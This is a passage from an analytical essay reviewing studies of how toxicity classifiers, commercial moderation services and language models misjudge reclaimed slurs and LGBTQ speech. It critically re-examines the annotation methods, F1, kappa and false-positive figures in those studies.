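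Some of the missing information could come from the people who label the data. Díaz and colleagues cite an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which raters were less likely to call a tweet toxic if they learned that it was probably in African American English. Raters who know drag culture might likewise recognise a read as banter. They wouldn't do so reliably, because members of a group differ and some never take part in such banter.

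A classifier could also use an account's history, which has improved the detection of racist and sexist tweets in other research. For drag queens, a record of friendly exchanges would be good evidence that the next insult is friendly too. But the platform would have to infer and store information about its users' identities, including facts about sexuality and gender that some of them keep private. The record can also go out of date because people's identities shift with time and setting, as Díaz and colleagues observe. It would probably be least reliable for people who had recently come out, because their older posts would contain few examples of the words they now use among friends.

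## Reclaimed slurs judged by the people they target

Rebecca Dorn's study of Twitter users grouped by pronoun had no human judgments to compare with the classifier's scores. For a follow-up, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues asked transgender and non-binary annotators to judge short texts containing slurs for LGBTQ people. The annotators judged each text twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to (the in-group) and then that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when they supposed an in-group author and 82.4% when they supposed an out-group author.

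For the remaining texts, about two-thirds of the total, the annotators' verdict depended on who the author was. A classifier that receives only the text will misjudge these texts for one kind of author or the other.

### How the test set was made

The dataset, QueerReclaimLex, began with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Dorn and colleagues looked for tweets in which a slur did not seem derogatory but which Detoxify, the classifier from the pronoun study, scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They then created 872 texts by filling each blank with each of eight words: "queer", "dyke", "sissy", "femboy", "transvestite", two slurs for trans people and a short form of a slur for gay men.

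The team recruited six annotators through Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ researchers, and two of them judged each text as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Of the four annotators who described themselves, all identified with "queer", but only two identified with "dyke" and only one with a slur for trans people, so sharing the broad identity does not always mean identifying with a particular word.

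The annotators worked from a written definition of harm with 11 criteria. Nine, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, apply only to out-group authors. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, apply to anyone. The definition therefore made it almost certain that annotators would label out-group authors' words harmful more often than in-group authors' words, though the size of the gap depended on the annotators.

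They judged some in-group uses harmful, more often when the slur labelled another person or a group. They were less likely to judge an out-group author's text harmful if the author quoted the slur, recalled hearing it or objected to someone else's use of it.

### Five models and three prompts

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models from around 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave the language models three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained the definition of harm, an explanation of in-group and out-group, the post, and an instruction to score its harm from 0 to 1. The second prompt added a sentence stating whether the post's author was an in-group member. The third also included four worked examples with reasoning. In one example, the post's author describes a customer who refused to pay for coffee because a "transvestite"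 was serving her. The example gives the post a score of 0, on the reasoning that a trans person does no harm by describing such an event.

The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It equals 1 for a perfect classifier and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is very low.

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the in-group texts that annotators considered harmful (its recall), but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful (its precision). LLaMA 2 had a recall of 90% and a precision of 19%. Flagging every text would have given a precision of about 15.5%, so these two models barely separated harmful texts from harmless ones. Mistral was more selective, with a recall of 65% and a precision of 24%.

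Telling the models that the author was an in-group member helped only GPT-3.5, whose F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39. The worked examples had a larger effect, raising LLaMA 2's precision to 40% while its recall stayed at 78%. Its resulting F1 of 0.53 was the best on in-group texts. But Mistral became too lenient and missed 72% of the harmful texts.

Perspective and Detoxify also missed more than half of what annotators considered harmful when it came from outsiders. Detoxify's recall was at most 47%, and Perspective's was about 28%, calculated from its precision of 0.80 and its F1 of 0.41.

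### Texts plainly written by an in-group member

No model reached an F1 above 0.24 with any prompt on the 464 texts in which both annotators saw clear signs of an in-group author, such as "some of us" in a sentence about the group. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use these signs.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 464 texts were harmful, a number the paper does not give. It can be inferred from the recalls. Every reported recall on this subset is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth (0.60 is 9/15, 0.47 is 7/15, 0.93 is 14/15), which suggests that about 15 texts were harmful and 449 harmless. Detoxify's recall of 0.60 then means that it caught 9 harmful texts. Since its precision was 0.04, those 9 made up about 4% of everything it flagged:

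9 / 0.04 = 225 flagged texts, of which 225 − 9 = 216 were harmless

Because the paper rounds precision to two decimals, the number of harmless texts flagged could be from about 190 to 250. The same calculation gives the estimates below for the other models.

| Model and prompt | Harmful texts caught, of 15 | Precision | Harmless texts flagged, of 449 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9 | 0.04 | about 215 | 48% |
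| Perspective | 7 | 0.08 | about 80 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 14 | 0.05 | about 265 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples | 11 | 0.10 | about 100 | 22% |
| LLaMA 2, plain | 13 | 0.06 | about 205 | 45% |
| LLaMA 2, worked examples | 11 | 0.14 | about 70 | 15% |
| Mistral, plain | 11 | 0.08 | about 125 | 28% |
| Mistral, worked examples | 5 | 0.19 | about 20 | 5% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged well over half of the harmless texts, even though those texts showed that the writer belonged to the group. But F1 scores make the models look more alike than they were. Mistral got the highest score, 0.24, in a setting where it wrongly flagged only about one in twenty harmless texts but missed ten of the fifteen harmful ones.

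F1 also falls when harmful texts are rare. A good classifier that caught all 15 harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.06 on this subset, against about 0.27 on the full in-group set, where harm is more common. Comparing F1 between the two sets therefore can't show that the models did worse when the writer's membership was clear. They may have done better. For GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt, the published figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 70% to 80% on the full set, compared with 59% here, and the other two language models show the same pattern. Either the models made some use of the signs of membership or these texts were milder in other ways.

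The sample is small, too. Since each template produces eight texts, the 15 harmful ones could come from as few as two templates.

The team selected the original tweets for their high Detoxify scores, so Detoxify's false positive rate on this set is bound to be far higher than on ordinary posts by queer users. The selection probably raised Perspective's rate too, since both tools were trained on Jigsaw's comments. QueerReclaimLex is a good test of whether a model can handle difficult cases, but it can't show how often they occur.

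Another analysis avoids some of these problems because it compares texts that differ only in the slur. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' verdicts, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores with the plain prompt. These scores were highest for the two slurs for trans people and the slur for gay men. The choice of slur affected the models' scores less as the prompts gave more context, but the effect did not disappear.

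### When members of a group disagree

QueerReclaimLex uses its annotators' verdicts as the correct answers. In *IYKYK* (April 2026), Chance and colleagues doubted that members of a group agree enough to provide such answers. They took 100 posts for each of three words: a slur for gay men (the "f-word"), the n-word and "bitch" (the "b-word"). The posts came from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets, and included some that Detoxify scored high and some that it scored low.

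The team recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, and each annotator worked on one word that a community they belonged to had reclaimed. They judged whether a post used the word in a derogatory way, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

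Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high, but every question scored below 0.40.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
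| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The question about reclamation used Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular uses. The annotators were unanimous on only 3% to 7% of posts, and in almost all of those cases they had answered "neither". They never unanimously labelled a post as pride or as insular reclamation. These annotators could not apply the distinction consistently to isolated posts, though it may still be sound as philosophy.

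Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous posts. The f-word posts included some by British and Australian writers who meant cigarettes, and one of the b-word posts was about a dog. Another b-word post mentioned "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. A reader who knew the writer would often have known what they meant.

There were very few annotators, and the paper is inconsistent about how many. One passage reports six people for the f-word and nine for the b-word, and another reverses the two numbers. The first version is probably right, because the results contain 600 judgements per question for the f-word and 900 for the b-word. Six volunteers from an AI research community cannot represent LGBTQ people in general, and the team does not claim that they do. But if six people with so much in common disagree this often, a larger,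 more varied group is unlikely to be unanimous.

Despite their differences, the annotators were less likely to want a post reported if its author was in-group. They wanted to report the f-word posts in 29% of judgements if the author was in-group and 56% if not. The figures, all calculated from the published counts, were 24% and 54% for the n-word and 41% and 56% for the b-word. These gaps are much narrower than the one in QueerReclaimLex. Many of the posts were hostile whoever wrote them, and the instructions did not exempt in-group authors.

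### Which author Perspective's scores fit

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's "identity attack" scores. For each post, they calculated the absolute difference between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective's score. The average difference is 0 if the score equals the share for every post.

| Word | Average difference, out-group author | Average difference, in-group author |
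|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| N-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The team concludes from the bottom row that Perspective's scores better fit the assumption of an out-group author. That difference comes entirely from the n-word. The two figures are almost equal for the f-word, the only one of the three aimed specifically at LGBTQ people, and the in-group assumption fits slightly better for the b-word.

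Perspective's scores for the f-word were still a poor guide to what these annotators wanted, whoever they imagined the author to be. An average difference of about 0.3 is large, and the scores correlated less with the annotators' answers for the f-word than for the other two words. The score was much too high for a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, and much too low for a crude sexual remark about gay men that nearly every annotator would report if an outsider wrote it.

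The result for the f-word also depends on how the annotators' votes are counted. When the team used each post's majority verdict instead of the share of votes, the distance from Perspective was 0.69 for in-group authors and 0.30 for out-group authors. If two of six annotators would report a post, a Perspective score of 0.33 matches the share of votes, but under a majority rule the post counts as acceptable and any score above zero is an error. The majority rule makes Perspective look biased against gay speakers, while the share of votes makes it look equally inaccurate for both kinds of author. The share of votes reflects the annotators' judgments more faithfully, though the team's comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are well-calibrated probabilities.

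### What the interviews add

Seven annotators also gave interviews, three of them about the f-word. These interviews help to explain why members of one community can read the same post differently. One trans interviewee doesn't reclaim the f-word, because they associate its reclamation with gay men who are not trans and so see themselves as an outsider to it. A study that treats LGBTQ people as a single in-group would still count this person as a member. Another interviewee had grown up with slurs in a different language that carried associations of class and caste, and found the English word almost "chic" by comparison. They thought any word could do harm if the speaker meant it to.

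A third difficulty, raised by one interviewee, is that removing a post that contains a slur may protect a reader whom the word hurts but harm a writer who uses it with affection. The interviewee did not know what a better system would look like. They also distrusted moderation by private companies, because they had lost a Facebook Marketplace account and believed the reason was the word "trans" in their profile. Nobody appears to have checked that explanation.

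Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to settle such cases because it would support surveillance. Even a correct prediction would leave much unresolved, since people who share an identity disagree about the words. A panel of trans women might give Nora's assistant useful evidence of how other women use "dyke", but it could not establish what Nora means by it.

### Why one study found agreement and the other did not

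Dorn and colleagues report high agreement among their annotators, who gave the same answer for 83% of texts with an in-group author and 69.5% of texts with an out-group author. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 for the in-group texts and 0.60 for the out-group texts.

Dorn's annotators applied a detailed definition that specified how the author's identity should affect the answer, while Chance and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no training and told them to answer from their own experience. People who apply the same rule, even if they disagree about it, will agree more often than people who answer from their own experience.

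The posts also differed. Dorn's templates all came from non-binary users' tweets that had already seemed possibly friendly to the researchers, so the texts were fairly uniform. The *IYKYK* posts ranged from affectionate jokes to open abuse, and some did not contain a slur in the relevant sense.

The statistics may exaggerate the contrast. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most answers are the same. If annotators considered 15% of in-group texts harmful, 80% harmless and 5% uncertain, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about two-thirds of the texts, and actual agreement of 83% would give a kappa near 0.5. The published 0.80 is hard to reach with the ordinary formula, so the team may have used a version that treats "uncertain" as partial agreement. Before testing the models, they also removed 88 cases in which one annotator answered "harmful"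 and the other "harmless". That is a reasonable way to obtain clear answers, but it leaves out the texts on which community members disagreed most.

Researchers could find out how much each difference matters by giving the same posts to two groups of LGBTQ annotators, one with Dorn's definition and one without.

### LGBTQ raters often want more removed

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ people were more likely than others to call a comment toxic, so QueerReclaimLex does not show that they want more lenient moderation in general. Each participant rated 20 comments, and LGBTQ people had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, after adjustment for age, religion, experience of harassment and other factors. If 20% of other people would call a comment toxic, about 29% of LGBTQ people would. People who had been targets of toxic content also flagged more, with odds 1.48 times as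 high.

The largest increase, 1.84 times, was among people who considered religion very important. Very religious participants and LGBTQ participants may well have objected to different comments, so how often a group objects overall is a poor guide to which comments its members want removed.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) examined the comments on which groups differ. The Google and Jigsaw team formed three pools of raters: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned LGBTQ people. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 1.05 times the control pool's. The difference was larger for identity attacks (1.10 times) and threats (1.22 times).

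These small averages hide disagreements in both directions. The two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.5% of comments. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, considered it toxic to call homosexuality and "transgender sex" deviations from normal behaviour. Four of the five control raters flagged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", which no LGBTQ rater flagged. On the comments with large differences, the control pool found slightly more toxicity than the LGBTQ pool (6.6% against 5.3%).

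The choice of raters also affected the classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained on each pool's ratings. On the HateCheck sentences, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' ratings had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control model. It was also less likely to score harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" above toxic sentences about other people. On ordinary Civil Comments data, it had a lower AUC than the control model (0.87 against 0.90), which is unsurprising because general crowd-workers had labeled that test data.

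The odds ratio of 1.05 is far below Kumar's 1.64. One likely reason is that Goyal's raters had to pass a screening test, which explained the expected answer whenever they got one wrong. Kumar's participants had no such preparation. As with the two slur studies, shared instructions may have brought people's answers closer together, although Goyal's and Kumar's raters also judged different comments.

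### Who decides what to remove

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, September 2026) reanalyses Kumar's data to study removal specifically, so its results do not independently confirm Kumar's. Among people who rated the same comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents would remove it with a probability of 0.33, against 0.31 for others. This gap is much smaller than the one in toxicity ratings. Chen and Lee excluded non-binary respondents because there were too few for their method, so the result does not cover the people at the centre of QueerReclaimLex.

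They then simulated moderation by teams of 20 respondents. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it and applied that person's decision. They measured how much this lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group of users. When nearly all moderators were non-LGB, toxicity fell by 10% for LGB users and 18% for everyone else. It fell as much for LGB users as for others only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team, far more than their share of the population. When five moderators voted on each comment, the share needed rose to about 70%.

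The simulation may overstate the value of shared identity. Each comment had only about five ratings, and about one respondent in six was LGBTQ, so a comment's LGB rating often came from a single person. When that person was also the simulated moderator, the decision and the rating would match partly because the same person made both. The simulation also measures only how toxic readers find the remaining comments. It does not count the harm to writers when moderators remove harmless posts, which is the concern with reclaimed slurs.

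LGBTQ people can reasonably want a platform to keep a friendly post from another member of the community and remove a stranger's attack, even when both contain the same word. No single threshold can do both, and a separate threshold for LGBTQ users would help little. When Kumar and colleagues tried one with Perspective, accuracy stayed at 37%. Setting a threshold for each individual raised accuracy to 68% on average, but they appear to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same 20 ratings, which would exaggerate the gain.

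## Commercial filters and language models as moderators

A better model might score a friendly use of a slur lower than an attack, which changing the threshold cannot do. Several companies now sell services that compete with Perspective, and developers also use language models as moderators. Four audits published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether such systems still misread LGBTQ speech. LGBTQ identity terms still raised scores at all five services in the largest audit, and language models from 2024 agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs little better than chance.

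### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using texts from four research datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, HateXplain has short posts with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply stereotypes. A language model wrote much of the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, whose hateful texts mostly avoid slurs. False positive rates varied widely.

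| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

These rates cover harmless texts about anyone. Hartmann and colleagues write that the services flagged too much harmless speech related to Black and LGBTQ people, but they give no separate false positive rates for LGBTQ texts. They report pinned AUC, which Jigsaw's researchers abandoned because it misleads when a group has few harmless texts. Half of each group's texts were harmless here, so the measure avoids that problem and can reasonably be used to compare the services.

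| Service | Pinned AUC for LGBTQ texts, Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Google | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Perspective was among the better services for this group. It came first on Civil Comments, second on ToxiGen and third on HateXplain, although Jigsaw published Civil Comments and may have trained Perspective on some of it. Microsoft's score of 0.49 on ToxiGen is no better than guessing. A publisher that replaced Perspective with Google's or Microsoft's service in 2024 would probably have misjudged more LGBTQ texts. Switching to OpenAI's service could have helped or hurt, depending on what the publisher's readers wrote.

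It is less clear that LGBTQ texts were harder to judge than texts about other minorities. On Civil Comments, the three best services (Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective) got their lowest score of eight groups on LGBTQ texts, but on HateXplain, Amazon, Google and OpenAI got their highest score on them. This may be because explicit abuse in a short post is easier to recognise than abuse in a long argument about gay people under a news story. The HateXplain figures also rest on only 484 LGBTQ texts, against 2,674 in Civil Comments. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a smaller audit of four services, had concluded that biases towards women were mostly gone but biases towards LGBTQ people remained.

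### Swapping and hiding words

Datasets can differ in many ways besides the group they mention, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a test that changed one word at a time. They replaced a word for a minority with the matching word for the majority, such as "gay" with "straight" or "homosexual" with "heterosexual", and compared the two sentences' scores. Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates gave 25,738 pairs, more than half of them with LGBTQ terms, and HateXplain gave another 9,190.

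At every service, LGBTQ terms raised the scores more than terms for any other group did. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

If the word "gay" adds 0.24 to a sentence's score and the threshold is 0.5, a plain self-description that would otherwise score 0.05 still passes. A sentence that would otherwise score 0.30, perhaps because it contains a swear word or mentions violence, exceeds the threshold. The people most affected would be those who use strong language or discuss a painful subject when they write about being gay.

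The result also depends on the word chosen for comparison. Averaged across the five services, "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" scored 0.31 and "Being straight is fun" scored 0.25. But "Being white is fun" scored 0.33, so some words for majority groups evidently raise scores too.

To find out which words caused errors, the team hid words from misjudged texts in many combinations, had the service score each version, and averaged how much each word's presence changed the score (its Shapley value). For every service, an LGBTQ word was among the five words that contributed most to false positives in at least one of the two datasets. The word was "homosexuality" for Amazon and "gay" for the other four, and Perspective's list also included "queer".

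Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by type. The table shows some of these types as a share of each service's errors.

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Reclaimed word | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Other non-hateful use of a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
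| Objection to someone else's hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Hateful after all, in the readers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Neutral mentions of a group made up a much smaller share of errors for Perspective than for its competitors, which is consistent with Jigsaw's earlier attempt to fix this fault. Perspective's zero for reclaimed words is less reassuring, because it had the largest share of errors in the neighbouring category of other non-hateful slurs, and two readers could easily disagree about which category a post belongs in. The last row also means that the false positive rates above are somewhat too high, because some of the texts counted as harmless were not.

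Hartmann and colleagues suspect the cause that Dixon's team found in 2017: training data in which most sentences with "gay" are hateful. They cannot confirm it, because only Perspective, of the five, discloses much about its training data. Data that researchers share still has this imbalance. In the HateXplain sentences that Hartmann's team used for the swap test, 76% of those with an LGBTQ identity term were labeled hateful. A developer who trained a model on such data without adding harmless examples would probably recreate the bias.

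### Too strict and too lenient at once

A model that relies on particular words will also miss hate that avoids them. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, the lowest rate of the five services, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones, the highest rate. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", helped hateful texts pass.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found both errors in AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch. AutoMod holds suspicious messages for a human moderator to review. Whoever runs a channel can choose which kinds of content it looks for and how strictly. The researchers created channels that nobody else could see, set all the discrimination filters to their strictest level, and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

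| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and almost as large a share of the harmless ones. The right-hand column gives the rate for harmless messages, calculated from the share that AutoMod let through. On DynaHate, a dataset designed to fool classifiers, the two rates were equal, so a block there gave no information about whether the message was hateful.

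AutoMod, for example, held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" under its category for sexuality, sex or gender, but let through a message that called for putting trans students in a separate class so that they would not disgust the writer.

To test how much AutoMod depended on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then correctly blocked all 110, though the originals had expressed the same contempt. Surrounding messages made no difference to what it blocked. When the team sent 100 hateful messages on their own, AutoMod blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages.

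Twitch's written rules are more permissive than its filter, AutoMod. The rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when a speaker clearly uses them "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment". Shukla and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates are a poor guide to how AutoMod treats ordinary chat, because the team picked expressions that were likely to trigger it. The experiment also didn't include any reclaimed slurs, but if AutoMod blocks nearly every friendly sentence containing a milder expression, it is unlikely to allow friendly sentences containing a slur.

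A determined abuser can also get around such a filter more easily than a friendly speaker, who has no obvious reason to disguise a reclaimed word used in good faith. When the team altered sensitive expressions with changes such as extra spaces or odd spelling, the share that AutoMod caught fell from 100% to as little as 4%.

Language models were much better than AutoMod at finding hate. Shukla and colleagues gave seven openly available models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge messages. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod. The comparison did not include the educational and empowering sentences, so it does not show whether the models would also have been fairer to harmless speakers.

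### Slurs in positive sentences

Fasching and Lelkes's *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a stock phrase. Some of the names were ordinary terms and others were slurs. About 960,000 sentences were hateful, and some of these also urged readers to act against the group. Another 319,000 were positive, including some that contained slurs, and 60,000 were neutral.

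The systems scored the same sentences very differently, with averages for the hateful ones ranging from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. A higher average does not make a system more accurate, because the scores do not all measure the same thing (Perspective's measures toxicity). Hostility based on sexual orientation got the highest average of the 12 group categories (0.82) and the least varied scores, so gay people were among the groups better protected against blunt statements of hatred.

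*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports the results for the positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in these sentences, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the sentiment of the whole sentence.

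The second approach, which follows sentiment, can also misjudge speech. It would approve of a stranger who used a slur while calling gay people great, though many gay people would object, just as the annotators of QueerReclaimLex usually objected to slurs from outsiders. It might still flag a drag queen's joking insult. Neither approach considers the speaker's relation to the group, which the annotators relied on.

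The test is therefore better at showing how a system treats a word than whether it understands reclamation. It does establish that language models released within about a year of one another handled slurs in opposite ways. If a platform changed its supplier, a writer's usual way of talking could become a violation even though the platform's published rules had not changed.

### Eight language models on reclaimed slurs

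Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems directly on reclamation, using the 300 *IYKYK* posts that members of the targeted communities had annotated. Four were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard). They also included Perspective for comparison.

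They counted a post as reclaimed if most annotators, assuming the author belonged to the group, saw either pride or insular reclamation in it. They labeled about 59% of the posts reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

Agreement between each system and these verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three words combined. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance (a kappa below zero). For the f-word, agreement was low, with kappa above or below zero depending on the model family.

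Neither general-purpose models nor moderation systems had a consistent advantage, although Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

However, the annotators' verdicts are a weak standard. The annotators agreed very little on the question about reclamation, although merging the two kinds of reclamation removes some of that disagreement. The label "derogatory" also covers too much. A post that uses the f-word for cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, so even a model that understood it would have had to choose a wrong label. Low agreement with these labels is therefore partly due to the labels themselves, and a careful human outside the panel might not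 have scored much higher.

WildGuard's result is too extreme for this explanation. It flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its overall accuracy was 0.37, which implies that it let through only about a dozen of the 300 posts, all of which the annotators had considered derogatory.

But WildGuard's developers built it mainly to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and Chance and Chang gave it standalone posts. They treated its "harmful request" label as meaning "derogatory", although the annotators had judged how a speaker used a word. Chance and Chang acknowledge this mismatch and do not claim that WildGuard fails at its intended job. They tested it because platforms increasingly reuse such systems for purposes their developers did not intend.

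Llama Guard 3 is a fairer test because it works from a published policy. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that friendly use among members of a group does neither, so the policy as written allows it. Llama Guard nonetheless misapplied the policy, flagging reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at high rates and usually citing hate for both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

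Omni-Moderation made errors in both directions. It gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, and it scored many derogatory posts close to zero, especially those with the b-word. Its other results are harder to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as a system that returns scores and in another as one that wrote labels and explanations in response to a prompt.

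### What a written rule changed

If a moderation system is given a written policy with each post, a platform might be able to correct its errors by rewriting the policy. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, which returns the probability that a post violates a given policy. Its standard hate speech policy lists racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to a protected group. Chance and Chang scored every post under this policy, then scored the posts again after adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They counted a probability above 0.5 as a verdict of "derogatory".

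The added rule lowered the average score of reclaimed posts by 0.13 and that of derogatory posts by 0.06. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. Chance and Chang nevertheless conclude that the rule made ShieldGemma more lenient in general, not better at telling the two uses apart, and so increased the risk of missing real abuse.

F1 can rise in this way because most of the posts were reclaimed. If a program ignored the text and labeled a random share of posts as reclaimed, its precision (the fraction of those labels that were right) would be about 0.59, and its recall would equal the share it labeled.

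| Share of posts called reclaimed at random | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

F1 rises as much from the first row to the second as it did for ShieldGemma, without any understanding of the posts. ShieldGemma may not have been guessing, but its rise in F1 is not evidence of better judgement. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have earned a higher F1 than ShieldGemma reached with the rule.

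The rule may not have helped the model tell reclaimed posts from derogatory ones, though Chance and Chang suggest it did. Scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the gap between the two averages moved by 0.07 in the right direction. The model may have applied the rule more often to reclaimed posts, as intended. Or more derogatory posts may have had scores close to 0 or 1, where a general push towards leniency changes a probability very little. Comparing AUC before and after the rule was added would help to decide between these explanations, because AUC stays the same when scores shift but the order of the posts doesn't change.

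The effect also differed between words. For the n-word the average drop was 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, which is hardly selective. For the b-word the rule did slightly more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The overall averages then imply that the f-word was different. If the three words had similar numbers of reclaimed posts, the drops for the f-word would be:

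Reclaimed: 3 × 0.13 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.22

Derogatory: 3 × 0.06 − 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.00

On that assumption, the rule worked much as intended for the one anti-gay slur in the study. The estimate comes from 100 posts and rounded averages, and an uneven spread of reclaimed posts would change it. Still, it gives a reason not to assume the pooled result holds for LGBTQ speech.

Adding definitions to the prompt had mixed effects on the other systems that accept instructions. The basic prompt only asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. With definitions of both terms, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right. Chance and Chang left WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 out of this comparison because they had no comparable way to vary those models' instructions.

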